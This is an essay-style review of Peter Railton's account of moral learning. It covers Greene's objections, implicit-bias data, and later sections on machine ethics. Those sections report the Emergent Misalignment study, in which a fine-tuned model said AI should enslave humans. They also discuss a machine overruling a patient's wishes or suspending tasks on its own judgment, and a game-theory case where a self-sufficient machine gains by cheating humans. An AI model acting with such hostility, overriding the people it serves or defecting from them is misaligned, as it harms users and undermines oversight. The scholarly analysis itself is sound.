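Railton's most direct defence of a puzzling intuition concerns a story by Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say this was wrong and cite birth defects or psychological harm. When an interviewer points out that the story rules these out, many still say it was wrong but cannot explain why. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and attributed the verdict to an evolved flash of disgust.

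In Railton's variation, Janet and Matt spend the evening playing Russian roulette instead. Neither is hurt, and they too feel closer afterwards. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin for each of them, the chance of a death would have been about 31%. Nobody thinks their luck made the game acceptable. A causal-evaluative model represents what could have happened as well as what did, so people relying on one would condemn both pairs for taking a serious risk for fun. On this view, people who mention psychological harm to Julie and Mark may be giving their real reason, even though no harm occurred.

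The parallel shows that a happy ending doesn't make an intuition irrational, but not that risk explains this intuition. Siblings who climb without ropes risk their lives, and siblings who start a business together risk their relationship. We might call them reckless or unwise, but we don't react to them as people do to incest. A defender can also find some risk behind almost any taboo, including taboos that later generations regard as prejudice. To vindicate the intuition, Railton would need evidence that it weakens as people come to believe the risk is smaller.

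Few people have seen how sexual relationships between siblings turn out, so it is also unclear where an individual would have learned this. Greene accepts that good data may support the intuition, but he thinks the relevant experience probably belongs to our species and our cultures rather than to the individual. He thinks this makes little difference to the intuition's reliability, since evolution and culture also work by trial and error.

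### Greene's two conditions

Greene replies mainly to an earlier article by Railton, "The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale" (2014), in which a defence lawyer senses that she is losing the jury. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Greene imagines her facing a prosecutor who is even better at reading people. He plays on the jurors' racial prejudices and gets an innocent man convicted. The prosecutor's intuitions also come from long experience and sophisticated learning, but they are intuitions about how to persuade.

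Greene argues that reliable intuitions require good data and a good trainer. Good data is experience that is representative of the cases in which we will use the intuition. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean, but not to ice fish in Manitoba. A good trainer is a source of feedback that matches our values. A fishing instructor, for example, has to know which fish are worth catching. Other people's reactions or the learner's own feelings can also serve as the trainer.

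Everyday cooperation usually meets both conditions. We have plenty of experience of lying, stealing and broken promises, and other people soon let us know that they mind. Greene calls these problems "Me vs. Us" because they set one person's interests against those of the group. He is much less confident in intuitions about "Us vs. Them" problems, in which groups with different values or interests disagree. On abortion or capital punishment, for instance, people's own groups may reward them for sharing the group's view, and a more sensitive learner would then pick up the group's bias more accurately.

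Greene adds that conflicting moral intuitions must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not of a whole population. If 90% of people held the correct view, only 10% would be mistaken. Even so, conflict shows that somebody has learned a mistaken intuition, and people on both sides may feel equally sure.

Exotic dilemmas fail the first condition, because experience of ordinary shoves is a poor guide to a shove that is certain to save five lives. Greene concludes that we should not trust our intuitions about Footbridge. His argument is also a problem for Railton's explanation in terms of character. People have learned what sort of person shoves others by encountering shoves made in anger or cruelty, not shoves that saved five lives. Their model of the pusher's character may therefore be as unreliable in Footbridge as a stored aversion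 to pushing.

Greene illustrates the danger with three philosophical rats. Experimenters train them to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they are full. Back in the cage, the rats still feel they must press it. One, modelled on Kant, declares that pressing is a duty and tries to derive that duty from pure reason. Another, modelled on Aristotle, says that a rat who felt no urge to press must have a poor character. The third, modelled on Mill, notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, though she feels uneasy about it. Consequentialism is the view that only consequences ultimately make acts right or wrong. Greene thinks philosophers who reject it because of cases like Footbridge resemble the first two rats.

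The story shows how easily a philosopher could mistake a habit for an insight. It can't show that opposition to pushing is such a mistake, because we already know that the lever's only point was to deliver food, whereas Kantians deny that the point of respecting the man on the bridge is to produce good results. Greene acknowledges that consequentialism also rests on basic value judgements, such as that happiness is good, but he replies that these concern goals rather than particular kinds of action. That may make them more flexible in strange cases, but it does not prove that they are true.

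Greene says that he and Railton have no fundamental disagreement about the strengths and limits of learned intuition, and he quotes Railton's 2014 warning that biased experience produces biased responses. They differ over how much the limits matter. Greene thinks the main purpose of moral philosophy is to resolve disagreements, and he expects intuition to fail most often in those cases. He therefore wants people to reason explicitly about consequences and to study how their intuitions can go wrong. Railton is more willing to treat a persistent intuition as a sign that explicit reasoning has missed something.

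### What a philosopher may take for granted

Philosophers often reject a theory because it implies something that seems wrong, as when they reject utilitarianism because it tells us to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. One objection to Railton's approach is that even if a sophisticated learning process produced the intuition that pushing him is wrong, a philosopher who relies on it still needs to give a reason to trust it in this kind of case.

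Railton could reply that we believe our eyes without first proving that they are reliable. In the 2014 passage that Greene quotes, Railton compares learned intuition to perception, which gives us some justification for our beliefs, though further evidence can defeat it. But we can check what we see by touching it, measuring it or asking somebody else, and when careful observers disagree we look for an explanation. The objection therefore seems right about Footbridge, on which people disagree. It has less force against the intuition that hurting someone for fun is wrong, because almost everyone shares that intuition and it concerns a familiar kind of act.

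Victor Kumar takes a more favourable view in *Moral vindications* (2017), from the same special issue as Railton's paper. He argues that learning can attune people's moral responses to their material and social conditions, and that explaining a change in moral views this way can sometimes help to justify it. This would let philosophers defend particular learned intuitions by showing that people had responded to facts that mattered, but it would not entitle them to trust every learned intuition.

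### Learning whatever the feedback teaches

The experiments by Maier and colleagues show how much a moral lesson can depend on feedback. The experimenters made cost–benefit choices succeed for one group of participants and rule-following succeed for the other. Both groups learned sensibly from what they saw, but the first shifted toward cost–benefit reasoning and the second toward following rules.

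The lessons also carried over to decisions about real charities. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between conventional medical research and a charity that promotes human challenge trials, which deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. Participants whose cost–benefit choices had succeeded gave the challenge-trial charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 from the other group. A larger follow-up found no reliable difference in donations across all participants, but found one among those who had learned about the two approaches in general.

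Maier and colleagues used participants' own evaluations to decide which outcomes were good, so the experiments could not test whether those evaluations were correct. The outcomes were also fictional, so they could not show which approach works better in real life. The researchers say they don't know which does, and that there is probably no single answer. They are still more hopeful than Greene, because they think seeing the results of our decisions can teach us what causes or relieves suffering.

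People can also learn rules that have no moral point. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. Pictures showed each group's members inside the spots of a die. The groups were the same size, but one die had more spots than the other. Feedback taught some participants to save the group on the die with fewer spots, and others to save the group on the die with more. But in a second experiment, when the learned rule conflicted with saving more people, participants preferred to save more people.

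### Prejudice learned and unlearned

Railton applies his warning about skewed experience to implicit bias, the automatic association of some groups with good or bad qualities. He notes that this bias does not seem fully established until about the age of six, and that it often favours high-status groups even among children from low-status ones. This suggests that children learn it from the social hierarchy around them rather than simply preferring their own group. If so, different experience should help to undo it, and he cites research supporting shared activities in which people from different groups work towards a common goal and take one another's perspective.

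Railton's main example is the change in attitudes to gay people. As more gay people became open about their sexuality, heterosexual people realised that they already had gay friends, relatives and colleagues. He credits this experience with a dramatic fall in prejudice, especially among the young. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022) confirms the fall, using more than 7.1 million tests by US visitors to the Project Implicit website. The implicit tests measure how much faster people sort words and pictures when a group shares a response with good words rather than bad ones. Between 2007 and 2020, implicit bias about sexuality fell by 65%, compared with 26% for race and 25% for skin tone. Implicit bias about age, disability and body weight hardly changed. The fall in bias about sexuality is difficult to reconcile with a fixed, inborn disgust, although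 the website's visitors are not a random sample of Americans.

The cause is less certain. Charlesworth lists widespread contact with gay people as one of several hypotheses that need further study. Greene suggests that such contact might be unusually effective because gay children are born into families hostile to gay people, whereas a racist white couple will not unexpectedly have a black child. But most people also have older relatives, and implicit bias against old people has persisted. The University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) reports that Americans have also expressed less bias against old people, fat people and people with darker skin since 2007. None of these groups had been hidden, so greater openness cannot explain the whole trend.

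More recent evidence complicates the example further. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* reports that bias increased between 2021 and 2024. According to The College Fix's *Anti-gay prejudice increasing among young people, Northwestern professors say*, a preprint by Charlesworth finds that people under 25, who had shown the largest falls in bias, have become more biased against gay people. They grew up when gay people were more open than in earlier generations, so contact alone is unlikely to explain both the fall and the rise.

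The reversal is consistent with a learning theory, because people can learn prejudice from new sources as readily as they once unlearned it. But "learning" in Railton's sense implies getting something right, and we can't tell from the test scores whether that happened when prejudice fell or when it rose. To call the fall moral learning and the rise a setback, we have to judge that gay people deserve equal concern and that their relationships are not wrong.

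## What the account implies for machine ethics

If people learn morality by general-purpose means, a machine with similar means might learn it too. Railton says very little about this in *Moral Learning*, which discusses machines mainly as evidence about people. Between 2012 and 2016, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, produced programs that could recognise objects in images, play Atari video games and beat a professional at Go. Many researchers had expected such tasks to need far more hand-built knowledge. Railton calls this a glimpse of a "proof of possibility", because if generic learning can build abstract knowledge in a machine, perhaps a child can build it without an inborn module.

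The comparison with game-playing programs supports Railton's case for learning in general more than his case for moral learning. The programs could learn from the score or from who had won, but nobody has a similar score for morality.

Railton addressed machines directly in later work. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Moral Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that autonomous and trustworthy machines would need to evaluate situations in terms such as helpfulness and harm. His fullest treatment of the subject is a book chapter, *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020).

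### Judging a car instead of a driver

*Moral Learning* includes one set of questions about machines, which Railton put to his ethics students. Most of them, 82%, said a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians even if it would kill one person on the pavement (n = 33). Only 38% said it should swerve into a wall and kill its own rider to save the five (n = 37). This looks like the gap between Switch and Footbridge. At the next class, Railton asked whose point of view the students had taken, and 66% said they had imagined being in the car (n = 35). After they saw that result, support for sacrificing the rider rose to 57% (n = 35), and a week later it was 63% (n = 33).

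Railton's explanation is that no individual agent's character is at stake. People judging Footbridge wonder what sort of person would push, but a self-driving car has no driver whose psychology they need to worry about. The students are choosing a general rule for a society whose members are sometimes riders and sometimes pedestrians. Railton also reports in the 2020 chapter that he asked students to imagine approaching the family of the person they had killed. After Switch they mostly expected to feel guilt, but after Footbridge and Beckon they expected shame, which suggests they thought others would see a defect in their character.

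Self-interest is a simpler explanation that also fits the car polls. Students who imagine themselves in the car don't want it to kill them, and they may set that concern aside once a teacher draws attention to it. The contrast with the trolley cases is less sharp than Railton suggests. 63% is still 19 points below 82%, though he describes the original gap as almost gone, and support for pushing the man off the bridge appeared to rise over a term.

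### How a machine might learn ethics

In the 2020 chapter, Railton starts from the fact that machines increasingly make decisions, in driving, healthcare or hiring, that we would not leave to a person who lacked ethical sensitivity. He means by ethical sensitivity a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. He doubts that engineers can provide it by programming in principles. Philosophers disagree about the principles, and even an agreed one would supply little of what a machine needs to apply it. A machine with a rule against breaking promises would still have to work out when circumstances had changed so much that a promise no longer binds. This resembles Railton's argument against inborn moral rules, but it is stronger here because machines have not evolved cues for recognising harm.

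Railton also doubts that machines should simply align themselves with the preferences or values of the people they meet. Children don't learn ethics that way, since by three or four they will resist an adult's harmful rule. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, he imagines a machine looking after an elderly person who asks it not to report a worrying vital sign. Railton wants the machine to consider whether silence is in the patient's interest. But adults are often entitled to keep things from their doctors, so overruling the patient could be wrong even if the machine's medical judgment were correct.

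Railton would instead give a machine a few priors like those he attributes to infants. Curiosity makes a learner look for patterns and investigate failed expectations, even when this serves no other goal. Defeasible trust makes it rely on its own faculties and on other people until it has evidence against them. The machine would then spend many hours watching people, predicting the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute, and would work with them on shared tasks. A self-driving car, for example, could learn when to push forward and when to give way in a crowded car park.

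Railton admits that he has no expertise in how to do this. One of his suggestions is adversarial training, in which a judge tries to distinguish the machine's predictions or stories from a human's, and the machine learns to escape detection. But this would teach the machine to resemble people, including people who cheat and bully.

On Railton's view, a machine could infer people's goals from their behaviour and give those goals intrinsic weight in its decisions without having feelings, just as a program could translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgia. He points out that governments and companies make commitments and hold themselves to norms even though they have no unified consciousness. But a machine, like a con artist, could predict people's goals without caring about them, so designers would have to build in that concern or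 find training that produces it.

Railton also wants machines to be able to question harmful goals. A machine that was somewhat uncertain about its instructions could notice evidence of harm or bias, then suspend the task or seek advice. He grants that this autonomy is dangerous but thinks obedience is more so, because malicious people would find obedient machines "very willing servants". When the interviewer asked how to weigh the benefits of a machine that improves our ethics against the catastrophe of one that has learned badly, Railton replied, "Wish I had an answer." His best defence is for trustworthy people and trustworthy machines to work together, which requires a way to tell which machines are trustworthy.

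### Aligning a machine without one true theory

Much of the Future of Life Institute interview concerns metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how we could know. Railton, a moral realist, thinks some moral claims are objectively true. He rejects aligning machines with average opinion, because it has changed greatly over the past 200 or 300 years and we think some of the changes were improvements. He thinks a machine should be able to learn the most justified values, and perhaps correct ours.

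Railton thinks designers can start work on ethical machines without first finding the one true moral theory. Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian methods are right, but engineers can still build a robot that learns about its surroundings in ways both sides would accept. Railton would similarly have a machine follow the principles that moral theories share, which include impartiality, treating like cases alike and looking for solutions from which everyone gains.

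This is sensible where the theories agree, but the maker of a self-driving car still has to decide whether the car should protect the rider or the five pedestrians. The analogy with statistics also fails in an important way, because Bayesians and their critics usually reach nearly the same estimate given enough data, while more data about runaway trolleys would not lead a Kantian and a utilitarian to agree.

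### Could a machine lose its ethics and keep its intelligence?

Railton's boldest claim is that ethical sensitivity may be hard to remove from a highly intelligent machine without damaging its intelligence. Somebody can remove ethics that engineers added to a finished system, but Railton suggests that ethical sensitivity might be part of how a system solves problems if it learned about people, language and cooperation together.

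Some of Railton's evidence comes from psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and lack of remorse. The research he cites finds that psychopaths, unlike the cool and calculating ones often shown in films, have deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes for themselves and others. These deficits make it hard for them to keep to long-term plans. But one of these studies, *Psychopathic Men* (2018), reports deficits in general mental ability and not in perceiving emotion. This fits a link between ethics and intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that psychopaths behave badly because they misread other people. Poor impulse control could also worsen both conduct and test scores, without either causing the other. And even if people need ethical sensitivity to develop their intelligence, they might not need it to keep that intelligence.

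Railton concedes that Machiavellian people, who manipulate others for gain, can be intelligent and successful. He replies that they exploit a community of knowledge that people like them could not have built. Self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely sooner than cars that used it to compete with each other. However, a machine trained on human writing starts with much of that community's knowledge. A company could also run thousands of copies of a machine that cooperate with one another and disregard the interests of outsiders.

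Railton hopes that even a superintelligent machine would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". A standard model from game theory shows what this depends on. Two players meet repeatedly. Each gets R per round while both cooperate and P when neither does. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets T once, after which neither cooperates again. Cheating does not pay if the probability of another round is at least

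(T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the machine gains nothing by cheating if the probability of another round is at least 0.5. If the machine becomes more self-sufficient and P rises to 2.5, that threshold rises to 0.8. Once P reaches 3, the machine does as well without us as with us, and it gains by cheating whenever the game might end. Even while cooperation benefited the machine, its good behaviour would be a means to its own ends, whereas Railton's criteria require moral concern to be more than that.

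Experiments on language models, which learn by predicting text, bear on the claim more directly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

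Betley and colleagues were not testing Railton's claim, so any connection is an inference. Their result suggests that a model's ethical dispositions are linked, because training in one kind of bad conduct spread to others. But Railton's claim also requires a substantial loss of intelligence, and a model that gives fluent, hostile answers has not obviously become much less intelligent. Its good conduct also took little training to disrupt, since 6,000 examples are a tiny fraction of what such a model learns from. Railton could reply that GPT-4o had never acquired deep ethical sensitivity, only a habit of giving acceptable answers. To test that reply, researchers would need to distinguish the sensitivity from the habit before they tried to remove either.

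### What a formal moral learner infers

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, from the same special issue as Railton's paper, specify a moral learner mathematically. It learns how people trade off one person's welfare against another's. In the model, someone who cares about others values an outcome at

U = (1 − γ)R₀ + γ(α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …)

R₀ is the person's own welfare, and R₁, R₂ and so on are other people's. γ sets how much the person cares about others compared with themselves, and each α sets how much a particular other person counts. These values come mainly from weights on six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everyone, for people one has a reciprocal relationship with, and for members of a wider cooperative community.

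The learner cannot observe how much weight people give to their own and others' welfare. It uses Bayesian updating to infer these weights from their choices, such as whether to give up some of their own welfare for someone else, or which of two others to help. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks Anna is equally likely to care only about her family or about everyone. She would help a stranger with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. If she helps a stranger, the probability that she cares about everyone rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. If she helps her brother, the learner finds out very little, because she would probably do that in either case. The learner can predict how Anna will treat people it has never seen her meet because it infers her principles instead of copying her actions.

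A machine still needs values of its own, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways it could acquire them. In external alignment, it moves the weights it gives to different people's interests towards those used by the people it values, starting with a caregiver. In internal alignment, it adjusts its weights to fit its attachments, as Huckleberry Finn's bond with Jim, who has escaped from slavery, might lead him to value other black people too. In simulations of a society whose members favoured their families and groups, attachments made people more impartial only when internal alignment was active. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to someone chosen at random, impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, this took about ten generations.

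A learner who comes to hate one outsider may also give less weight to outsiders in general, and external alignment can spread a demagogue's values as well as a saint's. The model also assumes an inclination to give other people's welfare some weight, which is more than Railton's argument suggests a learner should need. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could learn human values in this way, but they leave open how much structure to build in. A machine with too little would learn slowly and generalise badly, while too much might cause it to miss the variety of people's actual values.

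### Competence or a good imitation

Researchers now distinguish moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues set out a programme for testing competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes one obstacle they identify, the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two more: good judgement depends on many interacting considerations, and one model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks. Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests and tests that look for positive evidence of competence. An article from the University of Alabama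 at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives organ transplant allocation as a decision for which this evidence would matter.

New cases such as Railton's Beckon and Wave could test whether a model can do more than recall the usual verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, at least until the new cases enter its training data. Most existing tests are less demanding. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found a focus on whether models match human judgements about carefully curated scenarios. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead assesses whether a model can identify morally relevant features, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information.

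Identifying the relevant features is closest to what Railton means by ethical sensitivity, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) cites him for the idea. The researchers added morally irrelevant noise to cases and gave them to eight models. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had much less effect on the moral content of the lists. This is encouraging evidence that models don't respond only to surface wording, but a model that overlooked the same victim every time would also produce stable lists. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues, more pessimistically, that language-model agents lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It looks for structural conditions that competence requires and, like the first paper, doesn't use human answers as the standard. Checking for these conditions can reveal confusion, but an agent with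 consistently bigoted views could meet many of them.

### Learning what people approve of

The main objection to machine moral learning is that a reward signal or a body of human text may teach a machine what people approve of rather than what is right. If 70% of a society's writing on the subject opposes votes for women, a model that predicts this writing well will oppose them about 70% of the time. Reducing the model's prediction error brings its output closer to what people wrote, whether or not they were right about women's rights. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers has the same weakness if the raters share a prejudice.

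Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, examine this problem in reinforcement learning. They complain that developers often don't ask whether the people training a machine provide suitable information. The resulting behaviour may not carry over to new environments, and the only justification available for it is that it maximised the machine's reward.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking a cake if baking is ethical, and 3 for killing three people if killing is. If the wrong choice earns nothing and the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected reward without asking is 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing. Asking a companion first raises it to 2, so the agent asks, and kills the three people if it learns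 that killing is ethical. The problem's designers called this policy sensible because it has the highest expected reward, but Knoks and Slavkovik reply that maximising expected reward does not make a policy moral.

They want designers to keep a machine's moral rewards separate from its other goals. They also doubt that a single number can represent moral reasons. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology, because the promise remains a reason even though saving the child outweighs it. Giving each value its own reward function would keep these reasons distinct, but the values could not have a fixed ranking, because a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in another case. Even a separate, flexible moral reward could be mistaken, since somebody has to decide what it rewards.

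Railton has a partial answer. Human text contains moral criticism as well as majority opinion, so a model trained on the society's writing would also learn from the suffragists' arguments. A model that treated like cases alike and gave everyone's interests equal weight could reject the majority's position as indefensible, much as a child can reject a teacher's harmful rule. But it would need those standards to side with the suffragists, and learning to predict text does not supply them. Greene's point that a learner needs a trainer whose feedback reflects the right values also applies to machines.

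In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton accepts that moral learning needs priors, such as that pain is bad, but replies that all learning does, and that later evidence and argument can revise them. But like the slaveholder whom no event surprises, a machine that began by giving outsiders' pain no weight could predict that pain perfectly and never learn to give it any.
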